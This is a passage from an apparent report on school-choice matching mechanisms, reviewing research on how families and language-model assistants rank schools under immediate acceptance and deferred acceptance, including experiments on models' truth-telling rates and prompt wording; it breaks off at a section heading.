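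Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis using Strategic Reports*, developed a way around this problem and applied it to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each possible list gives a family a set of admission chances. A family that chooses well must prefer the chances from its own list to those from any other. The method compares many families' choices to estimate how much they value different schools, measured in miles of travel.

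Agarwal and Somaini estimate that 83 percent of Cambridge students got the school they listed first, but only 72 percent got their true first choice, because families avoided ranking competitive schools. The share of first choices that a district advertises under immediate acceptance therefore includes some families who gave up on their favorite school before applying. Even so, if families choose their lists optimally, the average student prefers immediate acceptance to DA very slightly, by the equivalent of 0.08 miles. That advantage shrinks if families have biased beliefs about their chances, and DA does better if they rank truthfully under both rules.

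Research on Barcelona has similar findings. Calsamiglia and Güell (2018) found that when the city unexpectedly changed its neighborhood priority zones, many families' first choices followed the new zones, which suggests that they were applying where they had priority. According to Babaioff and colleagues, a later study by Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell found that both sophisticated and sincere families did better under immediate acceptance than under DA, with sophisticated families gaining more. Private schools also let some families take more risks with their lists. Che and colleagues report that only 4 percent of Barcelona's schools are private, but that 14 percent of the families who took such risks ended up in one after missing their preferred public school.

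These estimates depend heavily on what researchers assume families believe about their chances. Almost any list could be the best choice for a family with certain preferences, so researchers cannot tell a mistake from an unusual preference by looking at lists alone. If they assume that families know the odds, they will take a mistake as a sign that the family really wanted the school it listed.

### New Haven and wrong beliefs

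Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, surveyed 417 households in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2015 and 2017. All had a child about to enter high school. They linked the survey answers to the lists of schools that families submitted. Families could list up to four schools, and New Haven used immediate acceptance in 2017 and a close variant in 2015.

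The families misjudged their admission chances by 37 percentage points on average. They greatly underestimated how much ranking a school lower would hurt their chances there. Still, 32 percent put a school other than their favorite first, so many were strategizing with bad information. Families who were more optimistic were more likely to rank their favorite first. The true chances did not help predict which families would do so once the researchers accounted for these beliefs.

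Kapor and colleagues used the survey to model families' preferences and beliefs, then simulated several changes. They measured the average benefit in miles of travel per trip.

| Simulated change | Average effect compared with the existing rule |
|---|---|
| Switch to DA, with truthful lists | Gain of 3.9 miles |
| Keep the rule and correct only the mistake about how rank affects chances | Gain of about 1.7 miles |
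| Keep the rule and give every family accurate beliefs | Gain of 4.5 miles |
| Switch to DA, but estimate the effect as if families already had accurate beliefs | Loss of 1.8 miles |

Accounting for wrong beliefs therefore changes which rule is better. The size of the gain in miles is uncertain. A simpler version of the model, which left out enrollment decisions, put the gain from DA at only 0.9 miles, but it also favored DA when it used the survey and immediate acceptance when it assumed accurate beliefs. Che and colleagues report that a study in Amsterdam found the same reversal.

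In New Haven, about 40 percent of households gained from the switch to DA, 30 percent saw no change, and the remaining 30 percent or so lost. Some of those who lost probably had accurate beliefs and had been benefiting from other families' errors. Poorer households gained more on average, though the estimate of that difference is imprecise.

In England, the effect on poorer families was the opposite. Che and colleagues describe research by Terrier and others on areas with selective schools, where immediate acceptance led richer families to avoid popular schools that would have admitted their children. This left more room for poorer students, who ended up in lower-quality schools after immediate acceptance was banned. The richer families' caution had helped people who ranked more boldly, as Pia's misreport did.

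### China's parallel mechanism

A district can also choose a mechanism between making every acceptance final at once and keeping every acceptance provisional until the end. Many Chinese provinces use one, called the parallel mechanism, for college admissions. It divides each applicant's list into bands of several choices. Within the first band, colleges hold applicants provisionally, as under DA. When that band is finished, those acceptances become final, and unplaced applicants compete for the remaining seats using their second band.

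Yan Chen and Onur Kesten, in a 2017 paper on Chinese college admissions, treat these rules as one family whose members differ only in the number of choices in a band. A band of one choice gives immediate acceptance, and a band that covers the whole list gives DA. They show that provinces that replaced immediate acceptance with a parallel mechanism moved to a rule that is harder to manipulate and produces more stable results.

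With bands of two, Ben could safely submit X, Y, Z. X would reject him in favor of Ana, and he would then displace Cal at Y before any place became final. But applicants still have an incentive to misreport between their second and third choices. An applicant with no chance at their two favorites may lose their third choice to someone who put it in the first band. Such an applicant would do better to use one of the first two entries for a college within reach.

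As with a capped DA list, applicants must choose carefully which colleges go in the first band, but they can safely rank those colleges in true order. They can also rank a favorite first and a safer college second, whereas under immediate acceptance they could lose the safer place by doing this. Longer bands make a forecast of admission chances less useful, but applicants can still use one to decide where to place their safer choices.

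### If only some applicants have a capable assistant

None of these studies involved AI assistants, so their implications for assistants are inferred from research on people. An applicant with a capable assistant is most comparable to one of Pathak and Sönmez's sophisticated applicants. In practice, though, an assistant would have less information than their model assumes, and language models may behave under immediate acceptance quite differently from what the theory predicts.

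With strict priorities, a family that gets a capable assistant should gain, or at least not lose. Parents who already strategize well would lose part of their advantage because their rivals would be more sophisticated. Families like Max's, who rank sincerely and depend on their priority at a second choice, would be most at risk. Being able to buy a better assistant could then give a family the same kind of advantage as belonging to a well-informed parents' group.

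Even a simple assistant might help. In Boston, many students who missed every school on their list needed only to drop an oversubscribed first choice to get a seat. An assistant with last year's application numbers could have given that advice. But this advice works best when few people use it, because the less popular schools also have limited seats.

Where lotteries decide most places, assistants could also help families who don't use them. If an assistant advises Pia to list Fir, Nora and Omar have better odds at Pine, but if it advises Ben to list Y, Cal loses a seat. Other families gain when assisted families stop competing for a school those others badly want, and lose when assisted families move into one they were counting on. A district would need data on families' preferences to know which effect is larger.

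A loyal assistant, one that submits the best list it can for its own applicant, would also consider the family's other options. It would tell Pia to settle for Fir if she had no private school place and to gamble on Pine if she did. Better advice could therefore increase the advantage of families who can pay for private school, even if every assistant were equally good.

An assistant that always ranked truthfully could occasionally help under immediate acceptance by discouraging rivals, as Quin discouraged Rosa, but only if other families knew about the policy and responded to it. If Quin and Rosa both used such an assistant, they would both list Bay and average 5 points each, which is less than either could get from their fallback.

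### If every applicant has one

If every applicant had an equally capable assistant, strategic applicants would lose their advantage over sincere ones. With strict priorities and full information, every equilibrium of immediate acceptance would then produce a stable assignment. Deferred acceptance (DA) gives applicants the best stable assignment, so with the assistants they could at most do as well as they would by ranking truthfully under DA.

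Applicants could also do worse than under DA. Eli and Fay are doctors who each prefer the hospital that ranks the other first. Under immediate acceptance, if both assistants play safe by listing first the hospital where their own applicant has priority, both doctors get their second choice. Neither assistant can improve the result by changing its list alone. DA would give both doctors their first choice. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (Çelebi, 2022) finds a similar danger when applicants repeatedly adjust their lists to the latest admission cutoffs. If they start out optimistic about their chances, the process leads to the DA outcome. If they start out pessimistic, it may cycle among assignments that are worse than the DA outcome for some applicants and better for none. Overly cautious assistants could therefore help cause the poor matches their caution is meant to prevent.

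With lotteries, universal assistance could make immediate acceptance slightly better than DA. Kapor and colleagues note that their simulation with accurate beliefs can also represent an informed "proxy" that knows how much each family values each school and submits the list on its behalf. Giving every family this proxy brought an average gain of 4.5 miles, about half a mile more than switching to DA. Removing only some of the families' errors brought limited gains, and immediate acceptance matched DA only once the errors had almost disappeared.

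People struggle to reach such equilibria even in simple settings. In a laboratory experiment by Featherstone and Niederle (2016), *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, groups of five students competed for four seats at three schools. All the students had the same preferences and knew the payoffs and priorities. Under immediate acceptance, high-priority students should have listed the best school first and the worst one second, because the middle school would already be full by round 2. Participants played repeatedly and saw the results, but they did not reach the equilibrium and were generally far from choosing the best lists. Software could do the calculation more reliably, but it would still have to predict the lists that other assistants were choosing at the same time. Last year's cutoffs could mislead all of the assistants if many changed their advice together.

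The proxy also needs to know more about the family than an assistant does under DA. It must know how much Pia prefers Pine to Fir and what she would do if she got neither, because her best list depends on both. Under DA with no cap, an assistant needs only her ranking. If a city adopted immediate acceptance on the grounds that every family now has a good strategist, it would take on all of these demands for a gain of perhaps half a mile.

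Assistants could also reduce the benefits of switching to DA if they kept giving advice meant for the old rule. Kapor and colleagues simulated a switch to DA with lists of up to four schools. The average gain was about 3.5 miles if every family ranked truthfully, 1.9 miles if half submitted the same lists as before, and 0.4 miles if all did.

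## How often do people misreport when the truth is safe?

Under deferred acceptance (DA), an applicant cannot gain by misreporting, but many people misreport anyway. These mistakes are the baseline for judging an assistant, since one that sometimes puts two programs in the wrong order could still do better than the applicant would have alone. However, researchers cannot see applicants' true rankings outside a laboratory, and most of the misreports they have found did not change where the applicant ended up.

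### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers decide how much each school is worth to each participant, so they know the true rankings. In a 2006 experiment by Chen and Sönmez, groups of 36 students competed for 36 seats at seven invented schools. Each participant submitted one list and knew nothing about the others' preferences. Under DA, between 55 and 72 percent of participants ranked the schools truthfully, depending on the preferences the researchers assigned.

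Later results range from 16 percent to more than 90 percent, according to *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026). *School Choice and Loss Aversion* (Meisner and von Wangenheim, 2021) cites a survey of the field by Hakimov and Kübler, which found that truth-telling seems to depend on several features of an experiment that don't affect which list is best. An assistant's truth-telling rate therefore means little unless people have faced the same task.

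Nearly all of these participants were students. Freer and colleagues ran the first such experiment with parents, recruiting 324 of them around Colchester in England, along with 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools. For each school, participants saw the number of seats, how many people had priority over them, and how many others liked it best. Parents earned £55 for a place at their favorite school and £2 for a place at their least favorite. The experiment assigned seats using deferred acceptance (DA), efficiency-adjusted DA, or a rank-minimizing rule, which ignores priorities and places applicants as high on their lists as possible on average.

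| Rule | Parents who ranked truthfully | Parents whose misreport got them a worse school | Parents whose misreport got them a better school |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26 percent | 13 percent | 0 |
| Efficiency-adjusted DA | 29 percent | 27 percent | 0 |
| Rank-minimizing | 23 percent | 41 percent | 6 percent |

Participants had to rank all seven schools, and even swapping the two worst counted as a misreport. Under DA, students did about as badly as parents, with truth-telling rates of 26 percent when they played for the same money as parents and 18 percent when they played for half as much. But students made the most blatant errors more often. Some participants were guaranteed a seat at their favorite school under DA if they ranked it first, and 16 of 48 students in this position failed to do so, compared with 1 of 24 parents.

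Truth-telling did not differ significantly between the three rules, so strategyproofness did not make these parents more honest, but it did make their misreports less harmful. An earlier experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten found more truth-telling under the efficiency-adjusted rule (67 percent) than under DA (44 percent). Their participants knew everyone's preferences and priorities and played 20 rounds, whereas the parents had partial information and ranked once. Practice probably does not explain the gap between the two studies, because truth-telling under the adjusted rule stayed flat over the 20 rounds.

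The adjusted rule guarantees a Pareto efficient assignment only if people rank truthfully. Freer and colleagues estimate that with the lists parents submitted, the assignment would be Pareto efficient about 3 percent of the time. When they replaced randomly chosen lists with truthful ones until 90 percent were truthful, the figure rose to 72 percent. Truthful assistants could therefore deliver much of the rule's benefit, although an assistant loyal to its user would sometimes have reason to misreport.

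A truth-telling rate is also a poor measure of the harm from misreporting. *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,022 participants. Under DA, about 92 percent of the untruthful lists left the participant's place unchanged, and the rest made it worse. Under immediate acceptance, where a truthful list can lead to a worse place, only 28 percent of participants ranked truthfully when they had no chance to appeal. Almost two thirds of the untruthful lists under that rule changed the participant's place, more often for the worse than for the better.

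### The same program with and without funding

Researchers find mistakes in real matches by looking for two options that nearly everyone would rank in the same order. Israel's match for graduate study in psychology, which adopted a version of DA in 2014, has such pairs. Some programs have both funded and unfunded places, and applicants rank the two separately. The funding is prestigious and comes with no conditions. An applicant who ranks a program's unfunded place above its funded one, or lists only the unfunded one, has almost certainly misreported.

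In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 672 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a program offering both funded and unfunded places. In 130 of them, or 19 percent, the applicant made the mistake of leaving out the funded place or ranking it below the unfunded one. Roughly half of the mistaken lists left it out. A dislike of scholarships would be an odd explanation, and it would not account for all of the mistakes, because 8 percent of applicants who ranked several such programs put the funded place above the unfunded one at one program but not at another.

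Carelessness is also an unlikely cause. The ranking page was simple, and a warning appeared whenever an applicant listed only some of a program's options. Some of the scholarships paid more than the median Israeli salary.

Hungary's college match is a similar test on a much larger scale. About 100,000 people apply each year, and they can rank the same course with and without a tuition waiver. The application fee depends on the number of courses, so adding the waiver version costs nothing. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) finds that 11 percent of applicants gave up a free chance at a waiver. *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2022) reports comparable figures for Israel and for Australian college admissions.

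| Match | Applicants who made the funding mistake | Share of these mistakes that changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, graduate psychology | 19 percent (130 of 672) | 2 to 8 percent |
| Australia, college | 35 percent (1,009 of 2,915) | 1 to 20 percent |
| Hungary, college | 11 percent | 12 to 19 percent |

The last column gives ranges because researchers do not know where the funded option belongs on the applicant's true list. Multiplying the two columns suggests that the mistake left 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the Israeli applicants, about 1.5 to 2 percent of the Hungarians, and 0.5 to 7 percent of the Australians with a worse result. An assistant that corrected every mistake of this kind would greatly raise the truth-telling rate but change few applicants' results. Those few could still gain a lot, since in Hungary a mistake that changed the result cost $6,600 on average.

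These percentages understate overall misreporting because they leave out applicants who put the wrong university first and those who never ranked an unfunded place.

### American medical students

In the residency match, researchers have had to ask applicants about their lists. For *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones (2016) surveyed 579 medical students in 2012, after they had submitted their lists but before they knew where they had matched. Seventeen percent said their list did not follow their true preferences. Only 5 percent of all respondents said they had ranked strategically, and two people said they had made a mistake. The other 11 percent gave different reasons, often a partner or a location. Many of them may have meant only that they had put their family ahead of their career. If so, their lists were truthful for the purposes of the match, and an assistant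 that "corrected" them would have made them worse.

People also fail to report their own mistakes. When Hassidim and colleagues telephoned Israeli applicants after the 2015 match, they reached 53 who had made the funding mistake, and only 29 of them said so.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, observed students' choices instead of relying on self-reports. In 2017, shortly after the deadline for the real match, they recruited 1,714 students at 25 medical schools to rank five invented residency programs for a simulated match that used the same algorithm. Students who matched received a gift card worth $50, $25, $15, $10 or $7.50, depending on the program, and those who didn't got $5. Every student had some chance at every program, so the only sensible list ranked the programs from the largest amount to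 the smallest.

Even so, 23 percent misreported. Most of them put the programs in the wrong order, and others left some out. They earned an average of $18.20, while the truthful students earned $22.80. Part of that gap exists because students with low test scores in the simulation misreported more often and would have earned less anyway. Students who admitted to misreporting in the real match also misreported more often in the experiment, at 33 percent compared with 23 percent. The experiment therefore seems to capture some of the confusion in the real match, though the real rate of misreporting could be quite different.

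### Who misreports

People misreport more when they expect to do badly. Rees-Jones and Skowronek assigned the test scores in their experiment at random, so the scores could not reflect a student's ability. The misreporting rate was 29 percent in the second-lowest tenth of scores and 14 percent in the second-highest. In a later draft of their paper, Hassidim and colleagues reanalyzed a laboratory experiment that used serial dictatorship, which is also strategyproof. Participants received a signal of their priority before ranking prizes. The same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the worst signal as with the best.

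In the Israeli match, applicants whom no program would accept on any terms were twice as likely as others to make the funding mistake. This partly explains why so few of the mistakes mattered, since these applicants would not have got a funded place anyway.

The evidence on reasoning ability is mixed. American medical students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning ranked truthfully more often, whatever their score in the simulation. Freer and colleagues used a similar test and found the opposite. Reasoning ability may help people rank truthfully if they have heard that honesty is best and lead others to try something clever, but neither study tested this. The results on gender also conflict. In the 2012 survey, men were more likely than women to say they had ranked strategically, while in the 2017 experiment women misreported more often.

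In Hungary, mistakes were more common among applicants with weak grades and, other things being equal, among those from richer families. In *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, an earlier draft of the Hungarian study, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018) found that when an applicant gave up a waiver by mistake, it went to the next person in line, who tended to be poorer. Many poorer applicants ranked only places with a waiver, so these mistakes also increased the number of people who got into college. Assistants that prevented the mistakes would help the applicants who make them but take some waivers away from poorer students.

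### Why people do it

Misunderstanding is the most obvious explanation. In a survey after the 2014 Israeli match, 18 percent of respondents said there was a strategic advantage in giving a high rank to programs more likely to accept them, although the organizers had told them otherwise. Most of them could not explain the advantage. Freer and colleagues doubt that gross misunderstanding caused the misreports in their experiment, because 88 percent of participants passed a quiz on the rule. But Gonczarowski and colleagues found that people can know how DA works without seeing that it is strategyproof, so participants who passed the quiz may still have been confused about which list to submit.

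The same person misreports more when their priority is low, which misunderstanding alone does not explain. Many applicants seem to leave out or demote options they think are out of reach. In 2012, the Hungarian government sharply cut the number of tuition waivers in business, law and the social sciences, while the number in most other fields changed little. According to Shorrer and Sóvágó, funding mistakes in the fields with sharp cuts more than quadrupled. The most common reasons Israeli applicants gave for making the funding mistake were that they thought their chances were slim or that they were trying to improve them.

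Artemov and colleagues show that misreporting can be widespread without affecting the match much. They assume that applicants may make mistakes as long as the expected loss becomes negligible in a large market. Under mild conditions, almost every applicant could then submit an untruthful list, and nearly all would still get the same places as with truthful lists. With many applicants, the score needed for each college becomes predictable, so applicants can tell which colleges they can safely leave out.

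Applicants often judge their chances badly, as the harmful mistakes in Hungary show. Sometimes programs tell applicants their chances. *Ethical violations and discriminatory behavior in the MedPhys Match* describes surveys of applicants for medical physics residencies in 2015 and 2016. About 10 percent said that at least one program had told them they would not match there, and roughly three quarters of those said it had affected their ranking. Dropping such a program does no harm unless the program would have accepted the applicant after all.

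Even harmless omissions can mislead people who treat the lists as evidence of what families want. Che, Hahm and He (2024), in *Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences*, studied proposals to reduce segregation in the high schools of Staten Island, New York. A method that took students' lists at face value predicted half as large a reduction in one measure of the racial gap as a method that allowed for skipped schools. An assistant that learned from past lists could make the same error and conclude that disadvantaged students do not want schools they left off because they thought they could not get in.

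Loss aversion could explain why someone who fully understands the rule would still misreport. In the model that Meisner and von Wangenheim use, applicants compare their result with what their own list led them to expect, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Suppose Ben is sure of Y and has a chance p of getting X if he ranks it first. Let d be how much more he values X than Y. Compared with listing Y first, the true list is worth

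p × d × [1 − k(1 − p)],

where k measures how much more heavily he feels losses than gains. The p × d is the ordinary benefit of a chance at X. The rest subtracts the expected disappointment, which arises because hoping for X makes Y feel like a loss. If k is 2, Ben should rank X first only if his chance of getting in is above 50 percent. The size of d makes no difference to this choice, because a better school is also a more painful one to miss. If k is 1 or less, the true list is always at least as good.

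The loss-aversion model fits the finding that people with poor chances misreport more. It also implies that confident applicants do better under DA than equally qualified pessimists. Consistent with this, Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that medical students who overestimated their own performance ranked truthfully more often, after accounting for other differences. To test the role of expectations directly, they asked a random half of the students to name the program where they expected to match and reminded them of it as they ranked. This did not change how many ranked truthfully. The result is weak evidence against loss aversion, since people may form expectations without being asked.

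Of the possible explanations for misreporting, distrust has the least support. In the same experiment, 97 percent of students trusted the NRMP to run the algorithm honestly. Most did not trust other students to rank truthfully, but this made no difference to their own lists. Students who trusted residency programs to rank applicants by quality were 5 percentage points less likely to rank truthfully themselves.

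Across these studies, applicants misreport most consistently when they think their chances of admission are poor. But poor chances don't explain why applicants leave out an unlikely option when listing it can't hurt them. Either misunderstanding or loss aversion could explain the omission, but an assistant should correct only a misunderstanding.

### What advice and explanations change

Official advice has not eliminated misreporting. The organizers of the Israeli match told applicants in every email and letter that a false ranking could only hurt them. They also answered questions about this on the website, trained department staff and sent a video lecture to anyone who asked how the rule worked. Nearly a fifth of the lists that Hassidim and colleagues could check still contained the funding mistake. The NRMP gives medical students similar guidance, but 63 percent of the 140 students surveyed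 at one medical school for *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) said that their perceived competitiveness would influence their list at least moderately.

The source of the advice seems to matter. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that students who received advice from the NRMP's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank truthfully, or 10 points after adjusting for other differences. Advice from fellow students had no clear benefit after the same adjustment. Students chose where to seek advice, so those who used the website may already have been better informed. Students' descriptions of the advice they received, from all sources, included a good deal that was wrong.

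Experiments give stronger evidence that bad advice does harm. Rees-Jones cites a laboratory study by Ding and Schotter in which participants passed advice to those who took their place, and truth-telling under deferred acceptance fell over time. In a 2014 experiment on third-party advice, Guillen and Hing found that wrong advice reduced truth-telling under a strategyproof rule. An assistant that repeats tips from parents' forums could reduce truth-telling on a larger scale.

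Guillen and Hakimov tested official advice in a field experiment published in 2018. Economics students ranked essay topics, and a rule called top trading cycles assigned the topics. Telling students that the rule was strategyproof increased truth-telling, while describing how it worked reduced truth-telling.

In the experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues, different descriptions of deferred acceptance (DA) changed participants' behavior less than their understanding. Participants ranked four prizes in each of ten rounds against three computerized players. None of the descriptions told them which list to submit.

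| Description | Average truth-telling rate |
|---|---|
| Almost no information | 48 percent |
| The menu, with full details of how to work it out | 50 percent |
| Plain-language definition of strategyproofness | 53 percent |
| How DA runs, round by round | 56 percent |
| The menu, without those details | 59 percent |

These averages combine two very different groups. Participants who scored below about 75 percent on the test of how well they understood strategyproofness ranked truthfully around half the time, and a higher score within that group made little difference. Most of those who scored above that level ranked truthfully 80 to 100 percent of the time. The short description of the menu worked best because it brought the most people above the threshold.

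Participants' answers to practical questions predicted their behavior much better than their answers to abstract ones. One practical question was whether they might sometimes have to rank their most valuable prize second or lower to earn the most money. An assistant could ask an applicant a similar question about their favorite program before they submit their list, and explain again if they get it wrong.

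## Do language models submit the true ranking when they are told it?

Under deferred acceptance (DA), language models usually submit the true ranking they are given, and do so more reliably than people. Two experiments from 2026 gave models the same task as human laboratory participants, who receive a true ranking, read the rules of a match and submit a list. Because the models did not have to infer anyone's preferences, any misreport came from how they handled the rule. Error rates depended on the rule and the model, and sometimes on a sentence or two in the prompt.

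### Markets in which models play every applicant

Hoshino and colleagues set up markets with five applicants and five programs, each with one place. Five copies of the same model, either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the applicants. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting at "none", the default. Each copy received its own true ranking, everyone else's true ranking and every program's priorities. The researchers prompted each copy to match as high on its true ranking as possible. They described the matching rule but didn't name it or say which list was best to submit.

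The experiment covered five rules, five sets of preferences and three settings: a job market, high school admissions and nursery places. Each combination ran 100 times with each model. A list counted as truthful only if it matched the entire true ranking. For DA and the efficiency-adjusted rule, the table gives averages for two sets of preferences that Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten earlier used with people.

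| Rule | Is the true ranking always best? | Models' truth-telling rate | People's truth-telling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Yes | 95 percent | About 55 percent |
| Efficiency-adjusted DA | No | 87 percent | About 70 percent |
| Serial dictatorship, random order | Yes | 99 to 100 percent | 40 to 60 percent, in other experiments |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Below DA in nearly every condition | Not compared |
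| Immediate acceptance | No | Far below the other rules | Not compared |

Unlike people, the models were more truthful under DA than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, as the theory predicts. However, running the same five applicants 100 times mostly measures a model's consistency and is weak evidence of how it would do with other preferences. The wording of the DA prompt is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix prints the description of the efficiency-adjusted rule under both headings. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, since the two rules produced different behavior in almost every condition.

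Even a 95 percent rate leaves many markets with at least one false list. If errors are independent, all five lists are truthful in 77 percent of runs at that rate, and in only 50 percent if the rate is 87 percent. DA's assignments were still stable in at least 86 percent of runs in every condition, because many misreports leave everyone's place unchanged. The efficiency-adjusted rule was less reliable. For two sets of preferences, truthful lists would have produced an efficient assignment under either rule, but the adjusted rule produced one less often than plain DA because more models misreported under it.

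Strategyproofness alone did not make the models truthful. Gemini's truth-telling rate under top trading cycles was mostly between 70 and 90 percent, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 generally showed the reverse. Hoshino and colleagues suspect that some of the models could not handle the more complicated procedures, which would fit the near-perfect results for serial dictatorship, the simplest of the five.

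Familiarity with the rule may also have helped. The written reasoning of some models included the rule's name and references to dominant strategies, neither of which was in the prompt. A model that recognizes DA can reproduce the result that truthful ranking is best without deriving it. That result is useful in a standard match but incomplete when a city caps the length of the list.

Under immediate acceptance, a low truth-telling rate is not a fault, since a loyal assistant should misreport when that helps the applicant. Misreporting often seemed to help here, as several applicants who misreported got a program they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had been truthful. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreports often left the applicant worse off, even in markets where the right misreport would have helped. Both comparisons are with the outcome when all five lists are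 truthful, so they mix the effect of an applicant's own misreport with the effects of the other four lists.

Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets of AI agents may need stricter guarantees of strategyproofness than markets of people. Their evidence comes from models that could see every other applicant's true ranking, which makes gaming the match as easy as it can be. An assistant in a real city would have to forecast those rankings, and might misreport just as often but with less success.

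Averaged over all conditions, truth-telling was also about 4 percentage points lower when the prompt called the setting a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, even though the preferences and priorities were the same. Efficient assignments were about 7 points less common. The difference came mainly from GPT-5.2, and it appeared under DA as well as under the more complicated rules. The words "job market" may lead the models to draw on advice about competing and settling, but the experiment cannot show this. If the effect is real, it is a concern for the residency match, which is a job market.

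The experiment also let the models bargain without a match. Applicants and programs exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, and applicants could make formal applications at any point. When a computer paired them at random in each round, the result was stable in at most 60 percent of runs and efficient in at most 46 percent. Applicants who could choose whom to contact did better. A few conditions produced stable results nearly every time, but in most, stability was below 70 percent. For one set of preferences, 88 percent of assignments were efficient. Serial dictatorship, by comparison, was efficient in at least 99 percent of runs.

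### Obvious strategyproofness

A rule can be safe for honest applicants even if they can't easily see that it is. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious strategyproofness. At every point where a participant could depart from the recommended strategy, the worst result of following it must be at least as good as the best result of departing from it. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) used this standard to design their tests of language models in *Engineering Simplicity*.

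Submitting a list under DA fails this test. Suppose Ben prefers the schools in the order X, Y, Z, and only Ana has priority over him. If he submits his true ranking, at worst Ana takes X and he gets Y. If he puts Y first, at best Ana takes Y and he gets X. The best result of misreporting is therefore better than the worst result of honesty, even though the true ranking would also get him X when Ana takes Y. Ben can see that honesty is safe only by comparing the two lists separately for each school Ana might take.

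Serial dictatorship is obviously strategyproof if applicants choose in turn, because when Ben's turn comes, picking his favorite remaining school guarantees him that school. It is not obviously strategyproof if applicants submit complete lists instead. Hoshino and colleagues had their models submit complete lists, and the models were still almost perfectly truthful. Obvious strategyproofness therefore does not seem to be necessary for a capable model to submit the true ranking.

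Ashlagi and Gonczarowski showed in 2018 that no version of DA passes the test for every set of priorities. A step-by-step version can pass if the schools' priorities are similar enough. When each school has one seat, this requires that no school rank student a above b and b above c while another school ranks c above a. The earlier example with schools A, B and C breaks this condition, because A ranks student 1 above 3 and 3 above 2, while B ranks 2 above 1. Sibling and neighborhood priorities can easily create such conflicts in a real district.

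Another way to make safety easy to recognize may be to compare lists that differ only in the order of two neighboring entries, as Zhang (2026) suggests in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*. Suppose Ben's list has Y directly above X, although he prefers X. Swapping them changes his result only if both schools would take him and nothing higher on the list would. In that case, the swap gets him X instead of Y. Any false ranking of the same schools has at least one neighboring pair in the wrong order, so Ben can keep improving it one swap at a time until it is true. An assistant could explain DA this way without predicting anyone else's list.

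### How much weaker models misreport

Zhu and colleagues chose models that could follow the task but still made enough errors to show whether a change in presentation helped. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, all much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Four students competed for places at four schools with one seat each. Students A and B had priority over C and D at every school, but the order within each pair varied.

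Each model received its student's true ranking of the schools, the student's priority at each one, a description of DA, and a note that most applicants seemed to favor the schools in a certain order. The note is irrelevant under DA, but it could lead a model to avoid popular schools. The researchers aimed for 50 markets in each condition, each with new preferences.

Error was the share of school pairs in the wrong order on the submitted list. One version of the prompt also showed the possible results as a tree, in which the student applies to the first choice, then to the second if rejected, and so on.

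| Model | Pairs in the wrong order, standard prompt | Pairs in the wrong order, with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.8 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.6 percent | 2.8 percent |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Average | 4.2 percent | 1.7 percent |

These figures look much better than a truth-telling rate would. Four schools form six pairs, so an average error of 4.2 percent amounts to about one wrong pair for every four lists. If each false list contained just one wrong pair, a quarter of the lists would be false; if some contained more, fewer lists would be false. The truth-telling rate for these models could therefore have been as low as 75 percent. By the same calculation, it could have been as low as 54 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and must have been at least 94 percent for GPT-4o.

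### What a sentence in the prompt can do

The most effective change was adding a short statement that under DA "rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and that a student's ranking affects only the order in which schools consider the student. Average error fell from 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent, which means that at most about one list in 80 was false.

Several other additions made the lists worse.

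| Text added to the prompt | Average share of pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 percent |
| Rejections are safe | 0.2 percent |
| Tree of possible results | 1.7 percent |
| Think one rejection ahead | 7.8 percent |
| Think two rejections ahead | 5.1 percent |
| Predict what other students will do | 5.1 percent |
| Consider what other students expect you to do | 9.1 percent |
| Be averse to risk | About 18.8 percent |

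Asking models to think one rejection ahead raised Gemma's error from 2.6 to 12.7 percent and GPT-4o's from 1.0 to 4.8 percent, but hardly affected the other two models. Asking them to consider what other students expected raised Gemma's error to 14.3 percent and slightly lowered Gemini's.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that these prompts encourage a model to strategize about a problem that needs no strategy. The wording may also have contributed. In the one-rejection prompt, they asked whether a rejection should affect the ranking, and in the prompt about predicting other students, they asked whether those students' behavior should affect what the model does. Both are leading questions that favor a yes. The one-rejection prompt also replaced the full description of DA with a shorter one that left out that acceptances are provisional, so it fit immediate acceptance equally well. A model that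 interpreted the rule as immediate acceptance would have had good reason to rank cautiously.

The result for risk aversion is the most worrying in practice. The prompt told the model that it would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. Under DA, being risk-averse gives an applicant no reason to misreport. But worried families are likely to tell an assistant that they can't bear to end up with nothing, and a model might respond as it did to the prompt. That prediction is a guess, because Zhu and colleagues tested an assigned personality rather than a conversation with a nervous parent.

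The safety statement is false under immediate acceptance, so a company would need to check each city's rule before adding the statement to the standing instructions of an assistant used in many cities.

### Asking about one school at a time

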